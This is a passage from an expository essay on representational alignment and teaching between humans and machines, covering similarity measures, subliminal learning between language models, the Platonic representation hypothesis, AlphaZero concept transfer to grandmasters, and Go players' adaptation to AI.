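| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 2 | 2 and 0 |
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | −1 | 1 | 1 and −1 |

Learner A can apply the teacher's rule by answering "outpost" whenever its number is above one half. It can't tell an attacked knight from a safe empty square, but the rule doesn't require that distinction.

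Learner B represents both a real outpost and an empty square that a pawn attacks as the number 1. It has to give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one of the four cases wrong, whatever anyone tells it. In general, if a representation gives two inputs the same value, any rule applied to that representation gives them the same answer. A better explanation helps only if it changes what the learner encodes, as when a chess teacher gets a beginner to look at the pawns.

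Learner C has all the teacher's information but encodes it differently, so it would be wrong to read the teacher's numbers as if they were the learner's own. The learner first has to find the map from its two numbers to the teacher's. Half their sum is *k*, and half their difference (the first minus the second) is *p*. The Othello researchers had a similar problem until they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs."

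### Two ways to measure similarity

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, compares two systems by their patterns of distances. Researchers give both systems the same inputs and compute, for each system, how far apart its representations of every pair of inputs are. They then correlate the two lists of distances:

RSA(*X*, *Y*) = *ρ*(*D*_X, *D*_Y)

Here *D*_X and *D*_Y are the lists of distances and *ρ* is Spearman's correlation, which uses only their order. The comparison works even if one system is a brain and the other a network, because it doesn't require matching brain cells with activations.

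Another common measure is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. *X* and *Y* are now tables with one row per input and one column per activation, with each column shifted so that its average is zero:

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or enlarging it evenly doesn't change the score.

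On the four squares, learner C scores 1 on both RSA and CKA when compared with the teacher. Learners A and B both score 0 on RSA and 0.71 on CKA, although A can learn the rule perfectly and B can't. Both measures average over every difference between the inputs, while a lesson may depend on only one of those differences. Two large representations could therefore score very high and still not share the distinction that a particular lesson depends on.

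### Where similar geometry helps

Geometry matters more when a learner has to generalize from a few examples, because the learner will usually treat a new case like the nearest examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out how much geometry should matter. They describe a representation by whether it places item *i* closer to *j* than to *k*, for each set of three items. They define the alignment between a teacher and a learner as the share of these comparisons on which the two agree.

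Suppose the teacher describes a new object by answering such questions, and the learner interprets the answers in its own representation. If the two disagree on a share *ε* of the questions, the learner in effect receives each answer over a noisy line that reverses it with probability *ε*. Information theory gives the useful content of each answer, in bits:

*C* = 1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

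The number of answers the learner needs is proportional to 1/*C*. At 90 percent agreement, it needs about 1.9 times as many as at full agreement, and at 60 percent about 34 times as many. At 50 percent, the answers carry no information. Below 50 percent, they become useful again, because a learner that knows most answers are reversed can flip them. A plot of learning against alignment should therefore be U-shaped, with the worst results in the middle.

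Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely 491 image-recognition networks aligned with people in judging which images are similar, using more than 425,000 judgments from 1,200 people. They then trained simple classifiers on each network's activations with between 1 and 80 examples per category. The networks most aligned with people learned best, and the least aligned tended to beat those in the middle. The pattern was much the same on photographs selected because they fool most networks. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned networks were right 60 percent of the time, the five closest to average alignment 10 percent, and the five least aligned 31 percent.

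The experiment matches the theory less closely than it appears to. In the theory, the bottom of the U is at 50 percent agreement, but in the experiment it is near the average network's level of alignment. Most image networks probably agree with people on more than half of such questions, so reversed answers can't easily explain why the least aligned ones did well. Networks of the same design also tended to cluster. One family, BEiT, had very low alignment but learned well from few examples, so the left side of the U may partly reflect a few good designs. Alignment predicted about 20 percent of the variation in learning from a single example. Sucholutsky and Griffiths's results support their conclusion that alignment with people is often sufficient, but not necessary, for learning well from little data.

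These networks learned from labels, without a teacher who chose the examples. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) added a teacher. The teacher sees a grid of items with their categories and reveals one labeled item per category to a student, who has to label the rest. The student's grid has the same items, but the researchers can swap some of their positions. An item in the middle of its category on the teacher's grid may then be far from the other members on the student's, which makes it a misleading example. The researchers can also make the teacher less expert by giving it some wrong labels.

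In simulations by Sucholutsky and colleagues, students gave each item the label of the nearest example. Students of an error-prone teacher with a grid similar to their own often did better than students of a perfect teacher with a different one. The researchers also had machine teachers choose examples for 480 people. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 led to about the same accuracy as one with an error rate of 40 percent and an alignment of 0.8. The human experiment is less direct evidence about error rates, because the researchers varied those rates afterwards in their analysis.

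The human results were also less regular when each category filled a column of the grid. Many people apparently didn't expect columns and labeled the items according to other patterns, such as tilings. Telling them "each column is a category" would presumably have solved this, even with a scrambled grid, as long as the items in each column stayed together. Similar geometry seems to matter most when teachers can only point at examples.

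In simulations with whole classes, teachers adapted to their students by predicting how each would respond to the examples. This worked very well for a single student, but average accuracy fell quickly as the class grew, because no one set of examples suited every student's grid. The simulations also kept each student's grid fixed, whereas a real student may reorganize what she knows during a course.

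Making a learner's representation more similar to a teacher's can also do harm. In *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to perform 16 tasks with simulated robot arms from expert demonstrations, while also training its visual representation to resemble that of an existing vision network, the teacher. They tried 11 teachers. None raised the success rate by more than one point under the training conditions, and all 11 lowered it by 10 to 39 points when the researchers changed the lighting and textures and added distracting objects.

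Zhang and colleagues explain this with a grasping task. A new table texture changes the image a lot but not the movement the robot has to make, while moving a block a few centimeters barely changes the image but requires a different movement. They scored each teacher on whether situations close together in its representation are followed by similar expert actions. Across 14 teachers, this score correlated at 0.87 with success under the changed conditions, whereas two standard measures of a good visual representation did not correlate significantly with it. All 11 vision networks scored lower than the robot's own network, so copying them made its representation less suited to the task. One of them did help a different robot network that started with a lower score. A teacher's representation is evidently worth copying only if it captures the differences that matter for the task better than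 the learner's own does.

### Traits passed through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a kind of transfer that they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything else.
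4. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student often names the cat, although its training data contains no mention of animals. Cloud and colleagues found this mainly when teacher and student were built on the same model, and they attributed it to that shared starting point.

A simplified version of their argument goes as follows. Suppose both networks start with weights *θ* and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount *Δ*. On any set of inputs, its outputs change by about *JΔ*, where *J* contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small training step toward the teacher's outputs, its weights change in the direction *J*ᵀ*JΔ*. To see whether this is also the direction in which the teacher changed, multiply the two:

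*Δ* · (*J*ᵀ*JΔ*) = ‖*JΔ*‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step moves the student closer to the teacher or at least no further away, even if the inputs have nothing to do with cats. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because its derivatives are different. The argument also fits the procedure above only approximately, because the teacher's preference there comes from a prompt and not from a change in its weights.

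Later experiments suggest that a shared origin makes a large difference but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small language models whose starting weights and training data they could control. They counted how often a student came to favor the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and measured how much its probability of naming that animal had risen in those runs.

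| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even 19 percent is far above chance. But the strongest transfer between different models often appeared only after the student had trained so long that it became worse at language in general.

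Results for larger models also vary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training.

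Skills can also pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student built on a different model stayed at 9.5 percent accuracy, compared with 9.3 percent for its control. This student was capable of learning the skill, since it reached 80.9 percent when it trained directly on counting letters.

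Tang and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of on finished lists. Models of different origin then learned the preference too, and identical models had no consistent advantage. But this signal is less hidden, because it includes the teacher's probabilities for animal names. Leaving those names out of the training sharply reduced the effect.

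A sentence can teach someone whose brain developed separately from the teacher's, because many speakers share the meaning of a word like "round." The people who read the chick-sexing sheet only had to be able to see whether a bump was round. Number lists have no shared meaning of this kind, and most of their effect depends on the student's weights responding as the teacher's would. Consistent with this, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites earlier work in which hidden influence reached a different model more easily through ordinary text than through numbers.

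The effect of the numbers can also depend on irrelevant details. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named the wolf in about 50 percent of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard sentence as in training, but in only 13 percent without that sentence, compared with 9 percent before any training. Teaching in words should not depend on such a detail. A human expert also shares no starting weights with a network, so subliminal learning offers no obvious way to teach the network what the expert knows.

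### Do good learners end up alike?

Teaching would be easier if all good learners arrived at similar representations. Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015) discusses the hypothesis that there is a best way to organize the data for a given task and kind of data, and that capable learners tend to find it. People and machines that work very differently might then still form the same concepts.

In the comments, Jacob Cannell argued that this follows from what it means to be optimal. A real learner never finds the perfect solution, but the closer it gets, the fewer solutions remain. He pointed out that the first stage of human vision detects edges, and that artificial networks trained on photographs also learn to detect edges first. Sotala replied that the argument also assumes that the same organization is best for brain cells and for computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to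 it. He found the second assumption plausible for combining sight and touch, but less so for abstract mathematics, which is too recent for evolution to have prepared us for.

Another commenter asked whether people and machines are optimizing for the same thing. This matters because the Hex program had trouble with "dead" cells, a concept that mainly helps people save effort. Cannell also allowed that the best solution could have many equivalent encodings. Learner C's encoding is equivalent to the teacher's in this sense, but it still needs a map. So even if Cannell is right, teacher and learner would make the same distinctions but might still have to work out how one's numbers relate to the other's.

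In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues named the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. As evidence, they showed that better language models represent captions more similarly to how vision networks represent the matching pictures.

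*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of this similarity is an artifact of how it is measured. CKA between two unrelated networks is above zero, and it rises with the number of activations per layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by chance. Larger networks can therefore seem more alike even if they aren't.

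To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures and recomputed the score many times. They took the value *τ* that shuffled data exceed only about 5 percent of the time as the new zero point:

corrected score = max(0, (score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*))

For example, the correction lowers a raw score of 0.40 to 0.14 if *τ* is 0.30. Across 204 pairs of one vision network and one language model, compared using 1,024 pictures with text, it reduced the correlation between a pair's CKA score and its language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45.

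The correction made almost no difference to another measure, which compares only neighbors. For each item, it computes what share of the ten nearest items in one network are also among the ten nearest in the other. This score still correlated with ability at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as networks become more capable, they become more alike in which items are close to each other, but not in how close those items are.

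This conclusion is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the corrected CKA trend may have disappeared because of how the correction treats the best match among many layers, which would leave the question of wider convergence open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they use near or distant items.

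Other evidence suggests that the similarity has limits. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike (CKA score 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Training had apparently made them more different, and some of the remaining similarity probably came from their common design. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input before a decision, and on hard problems that they tended to get wrong. The paper compares this to mammals, whose early visual processing is similar across species while the parts of the brain that plan and decide differ much more. Cannell's example of edge detection also came from early vision, where convergence may be strongest.

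Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, tested a learner with very different experience. They trained a simulated agent to carry out instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a small grid world. The agent had read no text other than its instructions and learned only by imitating correct actions. Its representations of the instructions matched those of several large language models with scores of 0.70 to 0.73 out of 1, almost as well as the language models matched each other. But the 108 instructions combined only a few verbs, colors and objects, so some of the similarity may reflect which instructions share words.

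Researchers also disagree about what networks are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges this lack of consensus. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. A teacher doesn't need to settle this question, because agreement about neighbors would already help a learner generalize from examples as the teacher intends, though it doesn't guarantee that the learner can make any particular distinction.

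### Chess players in a brain scanner

If the hypothesis extends to people, strong chess players and strong chess networks should represent positions in similar ways. In *The Effects of Learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players*, Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2024) scanned the brains of 20 experts and 13 novices while they looked at 40 positions and judged whether each was better than the one before. Some of the positions contained a checkmate. According to the chess site Lichess, which wrote about a later version of the study, each of these was paired with a position that differed by one piece and had no checkmate. A brain region that responds differently to the two positions in a pair is therefore unlikely to be responding only to how the board looks.

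Linear classifiers could decode from activity in the experts' higher brain regions whether a position contained a checkmate and what kind of strategy it involved. Regions toward the back of the brain mainly encoded how the board looked. The researchers also built a network with one part that processes an image of a board and another that plays chess. On 5,000 positions, its early layers mostly reflected visual similarity, while its later layers were more closely related to Stockfish's evaluations. Both the experts and the network therefore seem to move from representing the board's appearance to representing its meaning, but many different representations could follow the same progression.

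In the more direct comparison, Costantino and colleagues checked which of the 40 positions experts, novices and two chess networks got wrong. The experts' pattern of mistakes was closest to that of Leela, which had learned through self-play, and the novices' pattern was closer to that of a weaker network trained on labeled examples. The researchers suggest that a network may need long training without human labels to resemble experts.

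A simpler explanation is that Leela and the experts both made few mistakes. The measure was the distance between the two patterns of errors, which is small for any two players who are nearly always right. The chick-sexing study had better evidence of this kind, because novices and professionals had trouble with the same pictures. The equivalent test in chess would compare experts with an equally accurate network to see whether they fail on the same positions.

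Costantino, Bilalic and Op de Beeck (2025), in *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*, compared 20 experts with 20 novices and report that experts encode high-level information in fewer dimensions. Learner A's single number is an extreme case of this, since it keeps the difference that the rule needs and drops another. If experts discard what they no longer need, an expert teacher and a beginner may have quite different geometries. *Expertise-dependent mental representation in chess* found some evidence of a difference in structure by having players sort tactical patterns. Experts' answers formed four clear groups, one for each tactic, while intermediate players' answers formed similar but looser groups. Teachers and pupils at these levels can still discuss forks, so a moderate difference in geometry evidently doesn't prevent teaching.

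### A trained bridge in place of a shared origin

QUEEN is the best evidence so far that one network can use another's representations without a shared origin. Its chess network has 15 layers with 1,024 activations per square, and its language model has 36 layers with 2,048 activations per piece of text. The two shared no starting weights, design or training data, and nothing in the training required their geometries to match. Yet Bhaskar and colleagues could train connections that mapped between the two, after which the combined system could answer nearly all questions about the board. This training was necessary, since the system played very badly when they skipped it.

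This worked because the chess network's activations contained the information needed to answer the questions. A bridge from learner B's single number would have failed, because training can't recover a distinction the number doesn't preserve. In a large network, a distinction is more often hard to read than missing. QUEEN could recover nearly every piece on the board, so anything that depends only on the current position was available in principle, including whether a pawn can ever attack d5. But the learner still has to compute the answer from the pieces, and it may not be able to. A real network therefore "can express the distinction" only if it can do so with the computation it has.

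It is less clear how much the language model contributed. It had almost no chess training, and the bridge has many weights of its own, so the bridge may have learned some of the chess concepts itself. The same problem arises with flexible probes, which can compute a concept that the network doesn't use. Training an identical bridge on a chess network with random weights would help test this. If the system answered the questions equally well, the bridge would be computing most of the concepts itself. The LLAMIA control with a network that doesn't play chess suggests that a bridge can't easily make up for a teacher that encodes less about chess.

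The bridge also needed a very large number of questions whose answers a program could check, which excludes judgments such as whether an outpost is worth a bishop. Nobody can connect a grandmaster's brain to a network in this way, so the map between a human teacher and a network has to come from words, examples and corrections.

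## Can a machine's knowledge be taught to human experts?

A network's knowledge also has to reach a grandmaster through words, examples and corrections. A chess program can easily produce more examples of good moves than anyone has time to study, but it is harder to pick out the ones that contain something new. McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in AlphaZero, and a grandmaster would learn nothing from examples of those.

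In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach those concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

Human and machine knowledge can be treated as two overlapping sets, *H* and *M*. Chess tactics such as forks and pins are in both. *H* − *M* is what only people know, and the "dead" cells of Hex are nearly an example. *M* − *H* is what only the machine knows. The best-known candidate is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators.

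Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the border of *H* is hard to draw. Every grandmaster knows about sacrifices and weak pawns, so a new chess concept will probably combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, or apply them in positions where people wouldn't think to use them.

### Searching AlphaZero's plans

A probe needs labeled examples, and nobody can label examples of an idea that nobody has. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search instead. If a concept is behind the line of play that the search chooses, it should be more strongly present in the activations along this chosen line than along a rejected one. The researchers therefore looked for the vector *v* that solves this problem:

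minimize ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to *T*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the list of activations in one layer after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the corresponding list for the rejected line. The norm ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and keeping it small tends to set most of them to zero. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

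As written, a vector of zeros would meet every condition, so a working version has to require some minimum lead. Suppose the lead has to be 1 and a layer has only three activations:

| Position | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 | Score with *v* = (0.5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen line, after one move | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Rejected line, after one move | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Chosen line, after two moves | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
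| Rejected line, after two moves | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line both times. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives the chosen line exactly the required lead, and no vector with a smaller sum does. Real layers have thousands of activations, so many vectors could fit one pair of lines by chance. To rule out more of them, the researchers compared the chosen line with several rejected ones that branch off at different points.

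The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games and kept those where two late versions of the network, 75 Elo apart, disagreed about the best move. To decide which layers to search, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' covered 7,857. In the raw input, the counts were nearly equal (728 and 730). The network's activations evidently reflect something in AlphaZero's games that is missing from human ones, but the extra directions don't necessarily correspond to useful ideas.

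### Can it be taught, and is it new?

The search produces a great many vectors. Some represent concepts that people already know, and others fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues removed most of them by testing whether they could teach the concept to another network:

1. Find other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. These are the concept's prototypes.
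2. As the student, take the latest saved copy of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that agrees with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the test prototypes.
3. Train the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. Test it on the others.

This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A candidate could fail because the earlier copies already knew the concept, so this figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable.

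In the examples that Schut and colleagues show, the student learned as much about the concept from 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as it would have from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned less. However, the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so they learned more than the one concept, and the prototypes may have been better teaching material in general.

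The student and the teacher in this test also came from the same training run. Networks with a shared origin can pass on things that other learners don't pick up, so a lesson that works for an earlier version of AlphaZero may not work for a person.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, then from those for AlphaZero's games:

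novelty = (error using *k* directions from human games) − (error using *k* directions from AlphaZero's games)

The researchers kept a concept only if this value was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1 percent. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

This measure compares games, which isn't quite the same as comparing what the players know. A grandmaster may know an idea and avoid it because it takes too much calculation during a game, or because something simpler works against a tired opponent.

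### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts that none of the others saw, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles without help. Then they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

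| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The two versions of the paper differ slightly on the fourth grandmaster's final score. In 2023, Schut and colleagues reported 44 percent, or 7 of 16. The journal version has 7 of 15 but still lists the gain as 6 points, which fits 7 of 16 better.

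All four grandmasters improved, but almost half of the extra correct answers came from one who had got every puzzle wrong the first time and so could not have done worse. The other three together went from 33 to 49 percent correct.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles should give a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain could still be significant, but not by much. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 percent of the time.

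One concept a grandmaster learned, going from zero of four puzzles correct to two, involves a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put it on g5, where it attacks nothing important and a black pawn can drive it away by moving to h6. The bishop then goes to e3 anyway, which gives the grandmaster's position except that the black pawn is now on h6. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

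Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a queen move to d2. White later pushes and sacrifices the b-pawn, even though it stands in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" and the plan with the b-pawn "not natural." Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common beyond well-known principles.

The 2023 version also discusses a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, with puzzles involving the pawn moves g4 and a4. Players make pawn moves like these for many reasons, so a few examples may not be enough to show which reason matters. Failures could also come from uneven tests, because the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, and with only four per test, one set could easily have been harder. They also mention overthinking. A player who has just seen several strange answers might well distrust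 a natural move that is right.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no human control group. The network students had one, since some trained on random positions. An equivalent group of grandmasters would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult puzzles from *other* concepts. Without this group, we can't tell whether the four grandmasters learned particular concepts or just learned to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think that players at this level look for surprising moves anyway.

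The scoring was also flawed, because a grandmaster who found a different but equally good move to AlphaZero's got no credit. Scoring each answer by how much it lowered the chance of winning would have distinguished better play from closer imitation of AlphaZero. The experiment is decent evidence that examples can bring a grandmaster's choices closer to AlphaZero's in new positions, but weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts the researchers had found.

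The lesson also contained no explanation. The grandmasters saw moves and continuations and had to work out the idea themselves, partly because the method produces a vector rather than a verbal explanation. They had limited time and couldn't try their own moves against the program to see how it would reply. Chess teachers explain ideas and respond to students' moves, so better teaching might well produce larger gains.

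### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go has had a much larger, unplanned experiment. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as still a rare example of machine-discovered strategies changing how people solve problems. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, strong Go programs became available to everyone, and nearly all serious players now study with them.

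Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the effect on 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo choose its own move in every position and estimate the chance of winning after each choice:

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

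If KataGo's move wins 55 percent of the time and the player's move wins 52 percent, the player's move has a quality of 97, which is 100 minus the three-point difference. Average quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17.

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game in the database. These new moves began to come earlier in the game, and they got better. They were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves at the same stage before AlphaGo, and only 0.09 points worse afterwards, even though the other moves had themselves improved by 0.60 points.

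The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, since professionals could have become better in those years for other reasons. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, describes better evidence from South Korea, where Go players doing military service without access to the programs didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that the overall improvement leveled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained much more than older ones.

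### Reasons or memorized moves?

Players could have improved just by memorizing the programs' moves. This is plausible for openings. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found the largest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement with the program's suggestions.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players were simply copying the programs' moves. They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of the total, and the remaining moves showed a similar rise. They also found a rise in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 percent of games had already departed from all earlier ones. Players also gave better replies right after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred sequence. Finally, they added 600,000 moves by a program to the database, as if these had been played before AlphaGo. If players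 had simply been copying the programs, many of the "new" moves should now have counted as old, but the trend hardly changed.

These tests make it very unlikely that players only repeated memorized sequences, but they don't show that players understand why the programs' moves are good. A player who has studied thousands of a program's positions may learn to recognize a good shape without being able to say why it is good, much as masters recognize chunks. This would also improve play in new positions. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could also still be another program's first choice.

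*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study, did find a benefit from seeing more than a program's moves. It used 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players and compared their play after the successive releases of two programs that offered different learning material. The players' moves improved once they could follow a program's reasoning, such as its evaluations and the lines it considered, rather than after they had seen only AlphaGo's moves. Evaluations and lines let a player check what would have happened after a different move, though they don't explain the moves in words. The four chess grandmasters saw AlphaZero's lines but couldn't check alternatives.

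Some people in the Go world still think players are mainly imitating the programs. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train by replicating the programs' moves, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches their choices over 37 percent of the time. That figure is unremarkable, since about 40 percent of all the moves in Shin and colleagues' data matched KataGo's, and most of the years covered were before AlphaGo. The two figures may not cover the same stages of the game, but a high rate of agreement clearly isn't evidence of copying by itself.

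*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks at style instead of single moves. The researchers measured how strongly the unsettled areas of a board depend on each other, using KataGo's predictions of who will own each point at the end of the game. They add a stone at a random point, see how the predictions for each group of stones and each unsettled area shift, and repeat this many times. Areas whose predictions shift together get a strong link, especially if they are close to each other. The largest eigenvalue of the table of links is the position's "tension," which is high when one move can affect many parts of the board.

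Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, then rose to a peak in 2016–19. It is now close to the level in games between strong programs. A general gain in skill can't easily explain this, because among amateurs, stronger players' games have lower tension. Beginners create a lot of tension by fighting at close quarters and leaving many weak groups.

But the rise began around 2008, eight years before Lee's defeat. Cerioli and colleagues connect this with an earlier generation of Go programs, but no program beat a professional on even terms until AlphaGo in 2015. Professionals would have had little reason to imitate weaker programs, so part of the trend may have a different cause.

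Human error rates also climb steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while those of tournament programs stay low. Professionals have apparently copied the way programs leave many areas unsettled, but have not become as good as the programs at handling the resulting positions. This would make sense if leaving areas unsettled is easier to learn than the calculation it requires.

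### Finding what a particular learner lacks

Schut and colleagues chose concepts that were missing from human games in general, not ones that a particular grandmaster was missing. A good teacher starts with the pupil's mistakes and tries to work out what the pupil believes. In *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built SENSEI, which does this for tasks requiring long plans. One of their examples is a novice cook who puts a raw egg in the microwave. Telling him to use a pot prevents this accident, but explaining that pressure builds up inside a sealed shell also prevents a later accident with a whole potato.

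SENSEI divides the knowledge needed for a task into components, such as what kind of thing each object is or what an action requires. If *v*ᵢᴱ is the expert's version of component *φ*ᵢ and *v*ᵢˢ is the student's, the knowledge gaps are

*G* = {(*φ*ᵢ, *v*ᵢˢ) : *v*ᵢˢ ≠ *v*ᵢᴱ}

The system compares the student's plan with an expert's. One network marks the components that probably differ, and a second infers what the student believes about those components. For instance, if a student has confused sugar with salt, only the component that specifies what each item is needs correcting. Separating the two steps makes the system less likely to correct things the student already knows.

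Hiranaka and colleagues trained SENSEI on simulated students with one false belief each, but it could also handle students with two or three. In a test with 20 people, it corrected 90 percent of their misconceptions.

This worked because the expert's knowledge was written as explicit rules, which gave the system a complete list of places to look for misconceptions. AlphaZero provides no such list. SENSEI also assumes that students act sensibly on what they believe, so it could mistake a slip for a misconception. A grandmaster who misses a quiet queen move may not know the idea, or may have known it and miscalculated. Schut and colleagues asked their grandmasters to write down their thoughts on each puzzle, which would help a teacher tell which happened.

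### Everything a Go program knows

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan proposed the much more ambitious goal of knowing everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Someone who succeeded should be able to predict how the program would respond to a strange strategy without running it, and to write a new program that plays the same way without copying its parameters.

Many of those who replied thought this was impossible. One pointed out that much of the program's knowledge might be something like a weighted sum of 20,000 board features that happens to predict who will win. The weights have the values that work best, and there may be no shorter rule that produces them. A person could be told all 20,000 weights and still understand Go no better.

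Calculation may be a bigger obstacle than memory. Chess masters store a very large number of chunks, but they recognize each one at a glance, whereas using the sum would take 20,000 multiplications for every position considered. Human experts can only use knowledge in a form that suits human thinking, and converting it into that form may make it less accurate.

Others questioned what "knowing" would mean here. A game from the program's training may survive only as a tiny change in one of its weights, and that change means nothing without the rest of the network. Chess endgame tables raise a similar problem. Anyone can look up the correct result for any position with only a few pieces left, yet it isn't clear what there would be to understand about the tables beyond the method that produced them.

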